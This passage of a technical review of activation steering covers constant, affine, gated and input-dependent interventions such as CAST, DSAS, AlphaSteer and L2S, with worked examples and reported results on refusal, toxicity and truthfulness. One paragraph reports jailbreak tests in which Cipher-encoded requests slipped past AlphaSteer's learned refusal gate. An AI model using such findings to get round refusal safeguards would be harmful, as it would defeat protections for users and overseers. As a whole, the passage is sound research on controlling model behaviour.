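A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

If both covariances equal Σ, the middle factor is (Σ²)^(1/2) = Σ. Then A is Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2), which is the identity matrix, and the map reduces to h + (m₂ − m₁). If the covariances differ, A is not the identity and the optimal map is affine.

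In one dimension, the covariance is the square of the standard deviation σ. The map, which *Distribution Steering via Sliced Optimal Transport Control* (2026) also derives, becomes

T(x) = m₂ + (σ₂/σ₁)(x − m₁)

Suppose the source has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The translation subtracts 2 from every value, while the affine map is x/2 − 1.

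| Source value | After translation | After affine map | Change made by affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −3 |

The translation sends 4 to 2, four standard deviations from the target mean. The affine map sends it to 1, two standard deviations from the mean, as 4 was in the source. After the translation, 32% of the source values lie more than two target standard deviations from the target mean, compared with 5% of actual target values. Changing α would not correct this, because α shifts the distribution without narrowing it.

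*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) justifies both maps without assuming that activations are Gaussian. It considers affine functions that change source activations and leave target activations alone. Among those that make the two class means equal, translation by m₂ − m₁ makes the smallest average squared change. Equal means matter because, by an earlier theorem, no linear classifier can then predict the class better than one that ignores the activation. If the covariances must also match, the affine map above makes the smallest average squared change.

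These results do not show whether the steered model will behave as intended, because a nonlinear classifier may still be able to separate activations with equal means, and the model's later layers are nonlinear. The translation has one advantage over the affine map. By the equation for D, it remains the smallest change under any inner product, whereas the affine map depends on which inner product is used to measure distance.

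Singh and colleagues compared the two maps on short biographies. They moved the representations of men's biographies toward those of women's biographies, then trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. The table shows the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession, where 0 means no gap.

| Model | No steering | Translation | Affine map |
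|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

The affine map reduced the gap most in all three models and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. On another task, classifying the sentiment of tweets in two dialects, the two maps reduced bias about equally. In text generation with GPT-2 Large, the share of toxic completions fell from 25% to 16% with the translation and 9% with the affine map. Perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the translation and 30.7 with the affine map. Because the affine map also reduced fluency more, this comparison does not show which map would remove more toxicity at equal fluency.

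Estimating a full matrix takes a lot of computation and memory. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) reduces both by using linear transport maps that treat activations as independent of one another. These maps ignore any correlations between activations, and the result depends on how well the sample represents the activations.

A translation or even an affine map may not be enough if the source class consists of separate clusters. Suppose half the source activations lie around (0, 0) and should move to (0, 2), while the other half lie around (6, 0) and should move to (8, 0). The first cluster needs to move by (0, 2) and the second by (2, 0), so the difference in means is (1, 1). Adding this vector leaves each cluster centre about 1.4 units from its target, and no other strength brings either one closer.

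Unequal clusters can make the problem worse. If the first cluster contains 90% of the source activations, the difference in means is (0.2, 1.8). Adding this vector leaves the larger cluster's centre 0.3 units from its target, but moves the smaller cluster's centre from 2 units away to 2.5. The average distance still falls from 2 to about 0.5, so an average score could hide the fact that steering made the results worse for a tenth of the inputs.

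*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the related case of a target with two clusters and a source between them. A single translation sends every source activation into the gap between the target clusters, and no steering strength moves each one to its nearest cluster. If the source and target have the same mean, the difference in means is zero even though the distributions differ.

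A constant vector can be exact even when activations form clusters. Suppose harmful prompts form one cluster about weapons and another about fraud. If both need the same displacement to produce a refusal, one translation is exact for both. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* shows that activations on harmful instructions form coherent groups. To refute the third assumption, an experiment must also show that the groups need different displacements.

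"Be safe" plausibly requires different changes to the activations for different inputs. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) contrast a request for instructions to build a bomb with one for strategies to save taxes. A safe model would refuse the first and recommend a financial expert for the second. A vector for refusal would make the model treat the tax question as dangerous. In their tests on models that take both images and text, a single average vector reduced harmful content but was poor at directing users to an expert. Their own method, which learns to predict a vector from the input, did both.

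If "be safe" is two behaviours, each may have its own constant vector. The assumption could then hold for each behaviour separately, but a system that handles both requests would still need a way to choose between the vectors.

### The same response from later layers

The fourth assumption holds exactly at the end of the model. In Park and colleagues' formula, the log-odds of word a against word b are λ·(γ(a) − γ(b)). Adding cλ̄ to λ shifts them by cλ̄·(γ(a) − γ(b)). This shift does not depend on λ, so it is the same for every text. Probabilities can still change by different amounts in different texts, as shares of attention do when scores shift equally.

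Steering usually works best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues report that its effects on sentiment and toxicity peak there. They also describe a study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in which steering a 28-layer model worked best at the 15th layer. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers, so their guarantee does not cover the layers where experimenters most often want to steer.

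For a small step at an earlier layer, the effect is approximately

F(h + αv) − F(h) ≈ αJ(h)v

where F again stands for the later layers and J(h), the Jacobian, is a matrix of the rates at which their outputs change with each coordinate of h. Later layers respond alike only if J(h)v is the same for every input.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an activation in equal steps around the weekday circle at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect on layer 28 and on the output. The effect changed slowly near each weekday and rapidly between weekdays. The overall size of the Jacobian had seven low points, one at each day. The Jacobian result matters for constant vectors because it covers steps in every direction, including off the circle. The output changed more smoothly when they steered at layer 28 instead.

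Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle of weekdays behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous scale. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation toward the following day. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but explicit clock times moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lay 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving activations along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but moving them in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

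If other concepts have similar boundaries, the effect of a constant vector will not be proportional to α. An input may barely respond until the vector pushes it across a boundary, and inputs at different distances from the boundary will cross it at different values of α. The average effect over many inputs could then rise smoothly even though each input changes abruptly. The best defence of the fourth assumption is that ordinary inputs lie near the low points, so small steps affect all of them similarly. But small steps also have the least effect, and steering has to be strong enough to change the output.

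### Inputs that need no change

Singh and colleagues present their theorem as a justification for steering vectors, but the function in it is not a constant vector. It adds m₂ − m₁ to source activations and nothing to target activations:

s(h) = h + (m₂ − m₁) if h belongs to the source class

s(h) = h if h belongs to the target class

Adding the same vector to both classes would move the source mean to m₂ and the target mean to 2m₂ − m₁. Their difference would still be m₂ − m₁, so a linear classifier could separate the classes just as well as before. In the one-dimensional example, a typical target value of 0 would move to −2, four standard deviations away. The theorem therefore supports a gated vector whose gate returns 1 for source inputs and 0 for target inputs.

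Such a gate requires a way to classify each input. For the biographies, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network that identified gender with 96.8% accuracy. For toxicity, they steered an activation if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. This rule worked better than the classifiers they tried.

A constant vector can still be appropriate if every input needs the change. Someone who wants all of a model's answers to be more formal, for example, may not mind if the already formal ones become more formal too. But a refusal vector is inappropriate for harmless questions, where any new refusal is an error. A gate can prevent those errors, but when fully open it adds the same αv, so the intervention still relies on the first four assumptions for the inputs it steers.

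## How gated interventions work and what they assume

A gate computes a number from an activation and multiplies the steering by that number. Published methods differ in which activation they use, how often they recompute the number, and what it measures. In some methods it measures how likely an input is to need steering, and in others how far the input's activation has to move.

### Conditional activation steering

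In conditional activation steering, or CAST, Lee and colleagues use two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, usually one for refusal. The condition vector c represents a class of prompts, such as harmful ones. The method never adds c to an activation and only compares activations with it:

h′ = h + f(sim(hₚ, proj hₚ))αv

Here hₚ is the prompt's activation at the layer where the method checks the condition, and h is an activation at a later layer. The projection proj hₚ = ((hₚ·c)/(c·c))c is the component of hₚ along c, and sim is cosine similarity. The function f returns 1 if the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise.

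Since the projection lies on the line through c, the similarity simplifies to

|hₚ·c| / (‖hₚ‖‖c‖)

This is the absolute value of the cosine between hₚ and c, so hₚ and −hₚ get the same result. In practice, Lee and colleagues first apply tanh to each coordinate of the projection, which limits the values to between −1 and 1, but hₚ and −hₚ still get the same result.

To find the condition vector for harmfulness, they generated 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories and paired each prompt with a random harmless instruction. They averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens, subtracted the overall mean and took the first principal component, the direction along which the centred activations vary most. For the refusal vector, they attached 100 typical response openings to each of 100 instructions, using openings that refuse in one version and openings that comply in the other, and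 averaged the activations over only the opening's tokens.

The first principal component separates harmful prompts from harmless ones only if harmfulness accounts for most of the variation. Lee and colleagues warn that averaging over all tokens could let prompt length influence the vector.

A grid search then tries combinations of layer, threshold and comparison sign, and keeps the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful prompts that the rule flags. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model based on Llama 3, the search chose layer 7 and a rule that steers when the similarity is below 0.048, an angle of more than 87 degrees. The rule therefore applies the refusal vector to prompts that are almost perpendicular to the "harmful" vector or point away from it. The best rule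 for harmfulness steered above the threshold in four of the seven models and below it in the other three. The similarity therefore happens to differ between the two sets of training prompts but doesn't measure how harmful a prompt is.

In all seven models, CAST checked the prompt once, at an earlier layer than any it steered, so the steering could not affect the check.

The method can also combine conditions. To refuse both hate speech and legal questions, it runs two checks, possibly at different layers, and adds the refusal vector if either condition is met. Lee and colleagues built conditions for five topics by rewriting 1,300 ordinary instructions. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" and "Write three actions for a heist". They kept the form similar so that the versions differed mainly in topic.

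Reversing the comparison sign selects exactly the prompts that the original rule leaves alone. A health assistant could use a reversed rule to refuse every prompt that fails the check for health questions. Rules of this kind also led to refusals on topics absent from the training data, such as gambling and malware, because they only have to detect the permitted topic. They worked better when that topic was far in meaning from the others (such as hate speech) than when it was closer to them (such as legal opinion). Rules that added refusal for some topics and removed it for others sometimes interfered with each other.

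### A gate at every token

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), developed by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, recomputes its gate for every token at every steered layer. They built the gates for toxicity in five steps:

1. Take 32 toxic sentences as source inputs and 32 non-toxic ones as control inputs.
2. Run each sentence through the model and average its activations over the tokens at each layer.
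3. Compress each average to five numbers with principal component analysis.
4. Train a logistic classifier at each layer to label source averages 1 and control averages 0.
5. Merge the compression into the classifier's weights, so that it applies directly to an activation.

The result is one probe per layer,

g(h) = S(w·h + b), where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and its output sets how far the activation moves toward its steered value.

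The compression in step 3 guards against overfitting, because a linear classifier with more coordinates than sentences can usually fit any labels, including random ones. On the toxicity data, however, accuracy was about the same without compression, so the main benefit of compression there was faster training.

A later gate's output depends on how earlier interventions changed the activations. Suppose a toxic input starts with a toxicity of 3 and a benign one with −1. Three successive layers each have the gate S(2x − 2), where x is the current toxicity, and a steering vector that subtracts 2. The model itself leaves x unchanged between layers.

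| Input | Start | After first layer | After second | After third | After three constant vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3 | 1.04 | 0.00 | −0.24 | −3 |
| Benign | −1 | −1.04 | −1.07 | −1.10 | −7 |

The gate closes as the toxic input approaches the benign side. This happens only if w·v is negative, because adding v then lowers the gate's score. If v is perpendicular to w, the third gate opens as wide as the first. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues learn w from source and control inputs but v from source and target inputs, so their procedure does not guarantee that w·v is negative.

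The researchers train on sentence averages because they have no labels for individual tokens, and a toxic sentence may begin with harmless words. But the many harmless tokens in toxic sentences bring the averages closer together than toxic and non-toxic tokens are, which makes the steering vector too short. In a Gemma 2 model, the distance between tokens the gate rated clearly toxic and those it rated clearly non-toxic was 2.84 times the distance between the source and target averages. Moving only the toxic tokens therefore requires a higher steering strength than usual. This estimate depends on the gate's accuracy, because the researchers used the gate itself to sort the tokens.

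The choice of control inputs determines what the gate detects. In a demonstration that steered a model away from the topic of bananas, one source sentence gave the scientific name of the banana plant, and its control gave the scientific name of the domestic cat. The sentences have the same form, so the classifier has to distinguish them by topic.

Control inputs also help train the gate to close. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the gate and the steering map together with only a loss that rewards moving source activations toward target ones. The gate rose to nearly 1 for every input, which is the same as having no gate. To prevent this, they added a penalty on the average squared change in control activations.

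Some layers may not encode the unwanted behaviour clearly. DSAS can skip layers where the classifier's accuracy is low, or multiply the gate by max(0, 2A − 1), where A is the accuracy on held-out training examples. An accuracy of 75% then halves the gate, and 50% gives no steering.

### A gate for each neuron

GAPS, the method of Fereidouni and colleagues, combines the gate from CAST or DSAS with its fixed and changing masks over neurons.

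The fixed mask uses a statistic called AUROC. For each neuron, this is the probability that a random source example has a higher value than a random target example. A neuron that carries no information about the concept has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates the examples perfectly has 0 or 1. With n₁ source and n₂ target examples, estimates for an uninformative neuron have a standard deviation of

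s = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1)/(12n₁n₂))

The mask keeps neurons whose AUROC is more than 7s from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, that means an AUROC below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. With the 32 examples of each kind that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used, no neuron could pass, because 7s is 0.51 and even a neuron that separated the examples perfectly would be only 0.5 away.

For the changing mask, Fereidouni and colleagues fit one Gaussian to each neuron's values on source examples and another to its values on target examples. They steer the neuron only while its current value has a higher density under the source Gaussian than under the target Gaussian. If the two Gaussians have equal spread, the boundary between steering and not steering is halfway between their means.

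When the source and target spreads differ, the mask has a second boundary. Suppose a neuron has a source mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1, and a target mean of 0 and standard deviation of 0.5. The source density is higher above 0.83, but also below −2.16, because the narrower target curve falls off faster. At a value of −3, the mask therefore allows steering. The steering vector's entry for this neuron is −2, so at α = 1 the value moves to −5, farther from both means. Such values should be very rare in text like the examples, but may be less rare in other text.

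The mask also treats the source and target concepts as equally likely beforehand, which Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If both standard deviations are 1 and the means are still 2 and 0, the boundary is 1. If only one token in ten came from the source concept, accounting for those odds would move the boundary to 2.1, above the source mean.

A simpler mask steers a neuron whenever its value is within 2.5 standard deviations of the source mean. In the example, that range runs from −0.5 to 4.5 and includes the target mean, so the mask would steer neurons already at their target value. Comparing the two densities worked better than this mask in all eight combinations of model, gate and task tested.

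Both masks treat each neuron separately. In the earlier example, a true statement and a false one both have a first coordinate of 3, so no mask based on that coordinate alone can distinguish them, though a probe can. GAPS therefore still needs its token-level gate to make distinctions that involve several neurons.

### Moving an activation only as far as needed

A logistic gate measures confidence, not how far an activation needs to move. Two clearly toxic inputs therefore get almost the same push, even if one is twice as far from the benign side.

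Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, compute the distance directly. Their method, Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), trains a linear probe to predict the model's error, defined as one minus the probability it gives to the correct answer. It then finds the smallest shift d that brings the predicted error down to a threshold τ:

minimise ‖d‖² subject to w·(h + d) ≤ τ

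If w·h is already at or below τ, no shift is needed. Otherwise the shortest route to the boundary is perpendicular to it, so d is a multiple of w. Setting w·(h + d) equal to τ gives

d = ((τ − w·h)/‖w‖²)w

This is a cap on the activation's component along w, with the threshold rescaled by the length of w.

Hedström and colleagues choose τ using a separate set of labelled examples. They accept a threshold only if it improves accuracy by more than

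√(log(2K/δ)/(2N))

where K is the number of thresholds tried, N is the number of examples and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, 0.01 in their experiments. With 10 thresholds and 1,000 examples, the improvement must exceed 6.2 percentage points. With 100 examples, it must exceed 19.5. If no threshold qualifies, the method does not steer on that task at all.

The resulting guarantee assumes that later inputs resemble the examples. MERA also needs tasks with known answers, and *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) points out that it does not directly address open-ended text. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues add that MERA assumes the inputs to protect are the same as the target inputs, which is not true when the target is as narrow as a refusal.

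The activation capping in *The Assistant Axis* uses the same algebra with a floor instead of a ceiling:

h′ = h − min(0, h·v̂ − τ)v̂

Here v̂ points toward the model's default assistant persona. The researchers calibrated the floor on 912,000 responses, some from the default assistant and others from the model playing a character. They compared floors at four percentiles of the component along v̂, and the 25th gave the best balance between reducing harmful responses and preserving capabilities.

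That floor is close to the default assistant's average activation. If ordinary activations are spread evenly around the average, the intervention changes about half of them because they fall below the floor. It protects ordinary responses mainly by making only small corrections to activations slightly below the floor, whereas CAST does not steer ordinary responses at all.

Capping a single layer had too little effect. The best settings capped eight adjacent layers out of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 out of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

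### A matrix that acts as a score

The version of AlphaSteer's matrix that Sheng and colleagues fit is no more flexible than a gated vector, because it is equivalent to a linear score multiplied by a constant vector. The matrix is a product, MP. The projection P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along directions where benign activations have almost no component, and M maps what remains of a malicious activation close to a refusal vector r.

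Since every malicious prompt has the same target r, the best-fitting matrix has the form MP = ruᵀ for some vector u. The change is therefore

Δ(h) = α(u·h)r

where u·h is close to 0 on benign training prompts and, if the fit is good, close to 1 on malicious ones. For the two-coordinate matrix in the earlier example, u is (2/7, 1/7) and r is (−2, 0).

The vectors r and u completely determine AlphaSteer's fitted matrix. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, these vectors contain 8,192 numbers in total, while the matrix has 16.8 million entries. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues describe the number of parameters as proportional to the square of the number of coordinates, which matches the size of the matrix rather than that of the two vectors. Overfitting is still possible, because a few dozen prompts are not enough to determine thousands of coordinates of u without the penalty.

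Unlike a true gate, the score is unbounded. A prompt with a score of 3 gets three times the usual push toward refusal, and one with a negative score gets pushed away from refusal. Sheng and colleagues also have to choose how small a benign component must be to count as almost none. A higher threshold leaves more directions for detecting malicious prompts but allows more change to benign ones.

### What a gate presumes

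Gated interventions work only if the type of input can be read from the activations at the gate's layer and a single score ranks the inputs that need steering above those that do not. One vector must also suit all the inputs the gate selects. The gate's reading must remain valid in new contexts and after earlier steering.

The layer at which a gate can detect a type of content depends on the type. In a Llama 3.1 model, Lee and colleagues used a search to pick the layer, which gave layer 3 for crime planning and layer 7 for hate speech. A gate that checks only the prompt will miss a conversation that turns harmful during the response. A gate that checks every token can still react, but only once the text so far contains signs of the problem.

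Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues state that DSAS assumes linear separability. Where this assumption fails, they suggest a nonlinear classifier, which they have not tested. They also argue that the gate's output need not be an accurate probability as long as it ranks tokens correctly, because α sets the overall strength. However, correct ranking limits the steering of control tokens only if the gate also has a suitable threshold or a steep enough slope. For example, a gate that returns 0.6 for every source token and 0.4 for every control token ranks them perfectly, but it gives control tokens two-thirds as much steering as source tokens, and raising α increases both in proportion.

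Combining checks with OR lets an input qualify in several ways, so the method depends less on a single score. Lee and colleagues' software can also attach a different behaviour vector to each condition. Splitting a broad type of input, such as "harmful", into narrower types makes it more plausible that one vector suits each, but each split adds another condition to detect.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that capping thresholds calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages. If ordinary responses in another language fall below the English threshold, capping changes them unnecessarily. If those responses are far above the threshold, the persona can drift a long way before capping has any effect.

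Disguised requests pose a similar problem. Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on seven kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. With AlphaSteer, a Llama 3.1 model refused at least 92% of the prompts from each of six kinds, but only 63% from Cipher, which puts requests into code. The same refusal vector without the learned score made the model refuse every Cipher prompt, so the failure lay in the score.

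Earlier steering can change the activations that a gate reads. CAST avoids this by checking its condition before it steers. DSAS fits its gates on unsteered activations but applies them to steered ones. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues believe this mismatch matters little, because gates trained on steered activations performed about as well. This evidence is indirect, because those gates were trained jointly with the steering map, so the map changed too. The results of joint training also varied with the model and the type of gate.

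### Linearity used twice

A gate removes the assumption that every input needs steering. It also weakens the assumption that a direction works in every context, because a refusal vector no longer has to be harmless when the input is a recipe. But the gated methods described here still assume linearity, both when they detect a type of input from an activation's position along one direction and when they change the behaviour by moving the activation along a direction.

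| Method | Direction used to detect | Direction used to act |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | Condition vector c | Behaviour vector v |
| DSAS | Probe weights w | Steering vector v, or another steering map |
| GAPS | As in CAST or DSAS, plus single neurons | The selected neurons of v |
| AlphaSteer | Score vector u | Refusal vector r |
| MERA | Probe weights w | The same w |
| Activation capping | Persona direction | The same direction |

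Success at probing does not guarantee success at steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studied how models represent whether they can answer a question, and transferred probes and steering vectors between models. Transferred probes achieved 89% to 96% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Transferred difference-in-means vectors achieved 30% to 79% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, measured by how often the model declined to answer questions it was unsure about and would otherwise get wrong.

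Using the same direction for both purposes can therefore be a poor compromise. In the earlier example with true and false statements, moving along the probe's weights changed the topic as well as the truth value. MERA also always shifts activations along its probe's weights.

Detection is arguably an easier use of linearity than steering. It requires only that two groups of inputs fall on different sides of a boundary at one layer, whereas steering depends on how all the later layers respond. An experimenter can also replace a linear gate with a nonlinear one or with a text classifier and keep the same steering vector. Linearity is harder to avoid in steering, because without it the method is no longer a gated vector.

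The two uses can be tested separately. Comparing the gate's output with labels tests detection, and setting the gate to 1 on known source inputs tests the vector.

### When a gate helps

Gating can help when a constant vector works on the inputs that need it but does damage on others. In the smallest Qwen 1.5 model, applying the refusal vector only when Lee and colleagues' condition was met cut refusals of harmless prompts from 96% to 2%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell from 100% to 91%.

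Gating cannot correct a vector that is wrong for the source inputs, because a gated vector can move an activation only along the line between h and h + αv. In the earlier example, where two source clusters need different displacements, both cluster centres remain at least 1.4 units from their targets even if the gate identifies every source input correctly.

A gate can also detect the right condition when no available vector has the desired effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) lists several failures of steering. In one, found by Zur and colleagues, steering stopped working once a model had committed to a line of reasoning, even though the activations still encoded uncertainty. A gate could detect that uncertainty, but the vector it added would no longer work. Hedström and colleagues raise a related concern about their own goal of correcting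 a model's errors. These errors take many forms and may not share a single concept, so adding a vector may not correct them.

If every input needs steering and the vector already works at full strength, a gate can only add errors. All the prompts in Sheng and colleagues' jailbreak tests called for refusal. With the ungated refusal vector, the Llama and Qwen models refused all of them and the Gemma model refused 99%. With AlphaSteer, which multiplies the same vector by its score, the three models refused 92%, 97% and 98%. With CAST, they refused 81%, 67% and 73%, although differences in its refusal vector may explain part of that gap. On a separate set of safe questions, the Llama model answered only 4% with the ungated vector and 91% with AlphaSteer.

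## Interventions whose direction changes with the input

A gate controls how much of a vector to add, so it cannot correct the direction for an input where the vector points the wrong way. Other methods use the input to determine the vector. Some rescale the input's own activations. Others predict a vector from the prompt, choose one from a small set, or compute one from nearby examples. A related method has one vector per layer and predicts which layer to steer.

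### Rescaling the input's own activations

Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, propose a method called SADI. It runs the model on questions with a right and a wrong answer and averages the difference between the two last-token activations. A mask M then marks the K elements with the largest average differences, and the method amplifies those elements in each new input:

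h′ = h + δ(h ⊙ M)

The elements can be coordinates of the residual stream, neurons in the feed-forward blocks, or attention heads, which operate in parallel inside an attention block.

SADI is a fixed map that multiplies every marked element by 1 + δ and leaves the rest unchanged. The paper calls it dynamic because the added term differs between inputs.

SADI uses the average difference to choose which elements to amplify, and the sign of each element's current value sets the direction of the change. Suppose a neuron's value is on average 2 units higher with right answers. A constant vector would raise it on every input. With δ = 1, SADI doubles the current value, so 3 becomes 6 and −1 becomes −2. SADI assumes that a behaviour depends on particular components and that their values already have the right sign.

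On seven multiple-choice tasks, Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 64.9% without steering and 68.4% with the constant vector of Panickssery and colleagues. SADI averaged 70.1% when it rescaled attention heads. It averaged 67.2% with neurons and 66.1% with residual-stream coordinates, both below the constant vector, although the text of the SADI paper says that all three versions did better than that vector.

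An ablation gives a closer comparison by keeping the same heads but adding the average difference instead of rescaling. On a task where the model must give the right ending to a short story, rescaling scored 79.8%, the fixed vector 69.4%, and rescaling randomly chosen heads 71.9%. Wang, Yang and Peng attribute the fixed vector's lower score to a mismatch between the vector and the input's meaning. The result shows that amplifying these heads works better than shifting them, but not that each input needs its own direction, since both rules are fixed maps.

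### Predicting a vector from the prompt

Learn to Steer (L2S), the method of Parekh and colleagues, can produce directions that no single matrix could. It has four steps:

1. Append to each training prompt a completion that shows the wanted behaviour and, separately, one that shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Subtract the second completion's last-token activation from the first's, which gives a vector z for that prompt.
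3. Train a small network g to predict z from the activation at the prompt's last token.
4. For a new prompt, add αg(h) at every generated token.

The first step requires someone to know what good behaviour would be for each prompt. For new prompts, the network takes the place of that knowledge. Because the network has one hidden layer of 100 units, the method relies on the right displacement varying smoothly with the activation and being a combination of about 100 directions.

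The main test used 1,531 requests to LLaVA-v1.5, a model that takes images and text. Some were for help with harmful activities, and others were for legal, financial or health advice, where the desired response recommends an expert. In the table, the unsafe score is the share of responses that a safety classifier rated unsafe, averaged over a range of thresholds.

| Steering | Unsafe score | Recommended an expert |
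|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 25.0% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.183 | 22.4% |
| Average vector, completions suited to each request | 0.161 | 32.9% |
| Average vector, harmful-activity completions only | 0.089 | 27.6% |
| L2S | 0.082 | 39.5% |

L2S was not significantly safer than the constant vector built from harmful-activity completions (p = 0.75). Its advantage was in recommending experts, but the sample for that comparison was small. The percentages in the last column all match whole numbers out of 76, which suggests that L2S recommended an expert 30 times and the best constant vector did so 25 times.

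Parekh and colleagues also compared the vectors and found that those for the same behaviour were highly similar across inputs, while those for different behaviours were not. A classifier that chooses among three constant vectors might therefore do as well as the network, but the experiment did not include this baseline.

A hallucination test also raises doubt about whether steering needs more than one direction. The model has to say whether an object, such as a couch, is in an image, and the right answer is "yes" half the time. The vector z points from the wrong answer to the right one, so it runs from "no" to "yes" on half the questions and from "yes" to "no" on the rest. If these two directions are exact opposites, they average to zero. One direction might still be enough if its sign were chosen for each question. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 77.0% without steering, 76.2% with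 the average vector, 79.2% with L2S and 83.4% with vectors built from the known answers. L2S has to estimate whether the object is present to choose the sign, so its improvement over the unsteered model suggests that the activations hold information about the answer that the unsteered model does not fully use.

Gadgil and colleagues tested L2S on text models with their 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. Average steerability was higher with L2S than with a constant vector (2.10 against 1.26 in Llama 2, and 1.89 against 1.49 in Qwen 1.5). However, L2S could score well on these questions by predicting the answer letter. If the wanted answer is A on some questions and B on others, averaging cancels the difference between the letters, but an input-specific vector can retain it. In open-ended text, which has no answer letters, the advantage of L2S on safety almost vanished (−0.06 against −0.05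 in Llama, and 5.15 against 5.04 in Qwen), though it still led on truthfulness in Llama (0.89 against 0.72).

### Choosing among a few directions

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) restricts the choice to a few directions. It builds on inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds a difference in means to the attention heads where a linear probe best detects the concept. At each of those heads, IDEEA divides the positive activations into two to six clusters and the negative activations into the same number. It then pairs each negative cluster with a different positive cluster, and each pair defines a direction from the negative centre to the positive one. IDEEA chooses the pairing whose directions are most similar to one another on average.

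In the earlier example, the source clusters at (0, 0) and (6, 0) should move to (0, 2) and (8, 0). The correct pairing gives the directions (0, 2) and (2, 0), whose cosine similarity is 0. The other pairing gives (8, 0) and (−6, 2), with a similarity of −0.95. IDEEA therefore picks the correct pairing. An activation near (0, 0) receives the direction (0, 2), which the difference in means could not provide.

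For a new input, the nearest-cluster version finds the cluster centre closest to the current activation and uses the direction for that cluster's pair. The min-perp version uses the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation. Both assume that one direction suits every activation in a cluster, and the pairing rule also assumes that the right directions are similar to each other. With a single cluster of each kind, IDEEA would reduce to ITI.

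The main experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. The scores below are higher for answers that are both truthful and informative. SEA, another baseline, replaces each activation with a sum of two fixed projections, so it is a fixed map.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | SEA | IDEEA (min-perp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
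| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.271 | 0.572 |

The average gain over the unsteered model was 34% for min-perp, 17% for SEA and 16% for ITI. Much of min-perp's lead comes from the smallest Gemma model, whose score doubled from a low base. Across the other five models, SEA gained 21% on average and min-perp 20%. ITI, which uses constant vectors, beat min-perp on two of the six models.

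In Llama 2, the clearest benefit was a drop in uninformative answers. Their share was 37% without steering, 45% with ITI and 15% with min-perp. Wang, Li and colleagues speculate that truthful answers include confident assertions, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single direction tends to push a chat model toward refusals.

Results on other tasks were mixed. In a test of safe responses to toxic prompts, the nearest-cluster version scored 0.847 and ITI scored 0.791, but a constant vector from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, scored 0.917. The same kind of vector almost completely failed to change political slant, and min-perp did best on that task.

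### Following nearby examples

Kernelized Activation Steering (KAS), by Abdullaev and colleagues, needs no clusters. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two activations are, and scores an activation by its similarity to target examples b minus its similarity to source examples a:

Π(h) = average of k(h, b) − average of k(h, a)

It then moves the activation a distance η in the direction that raises the score fastest:

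h′ = h + η∇Π(h)/‖∇Π(h)‖

If the kernel is the dot product h·b, its gradient with respect to h is b. The gradient of the score is then the average target activation minus the average source activation, so KAS adds the difference in means, rescaled to length η.

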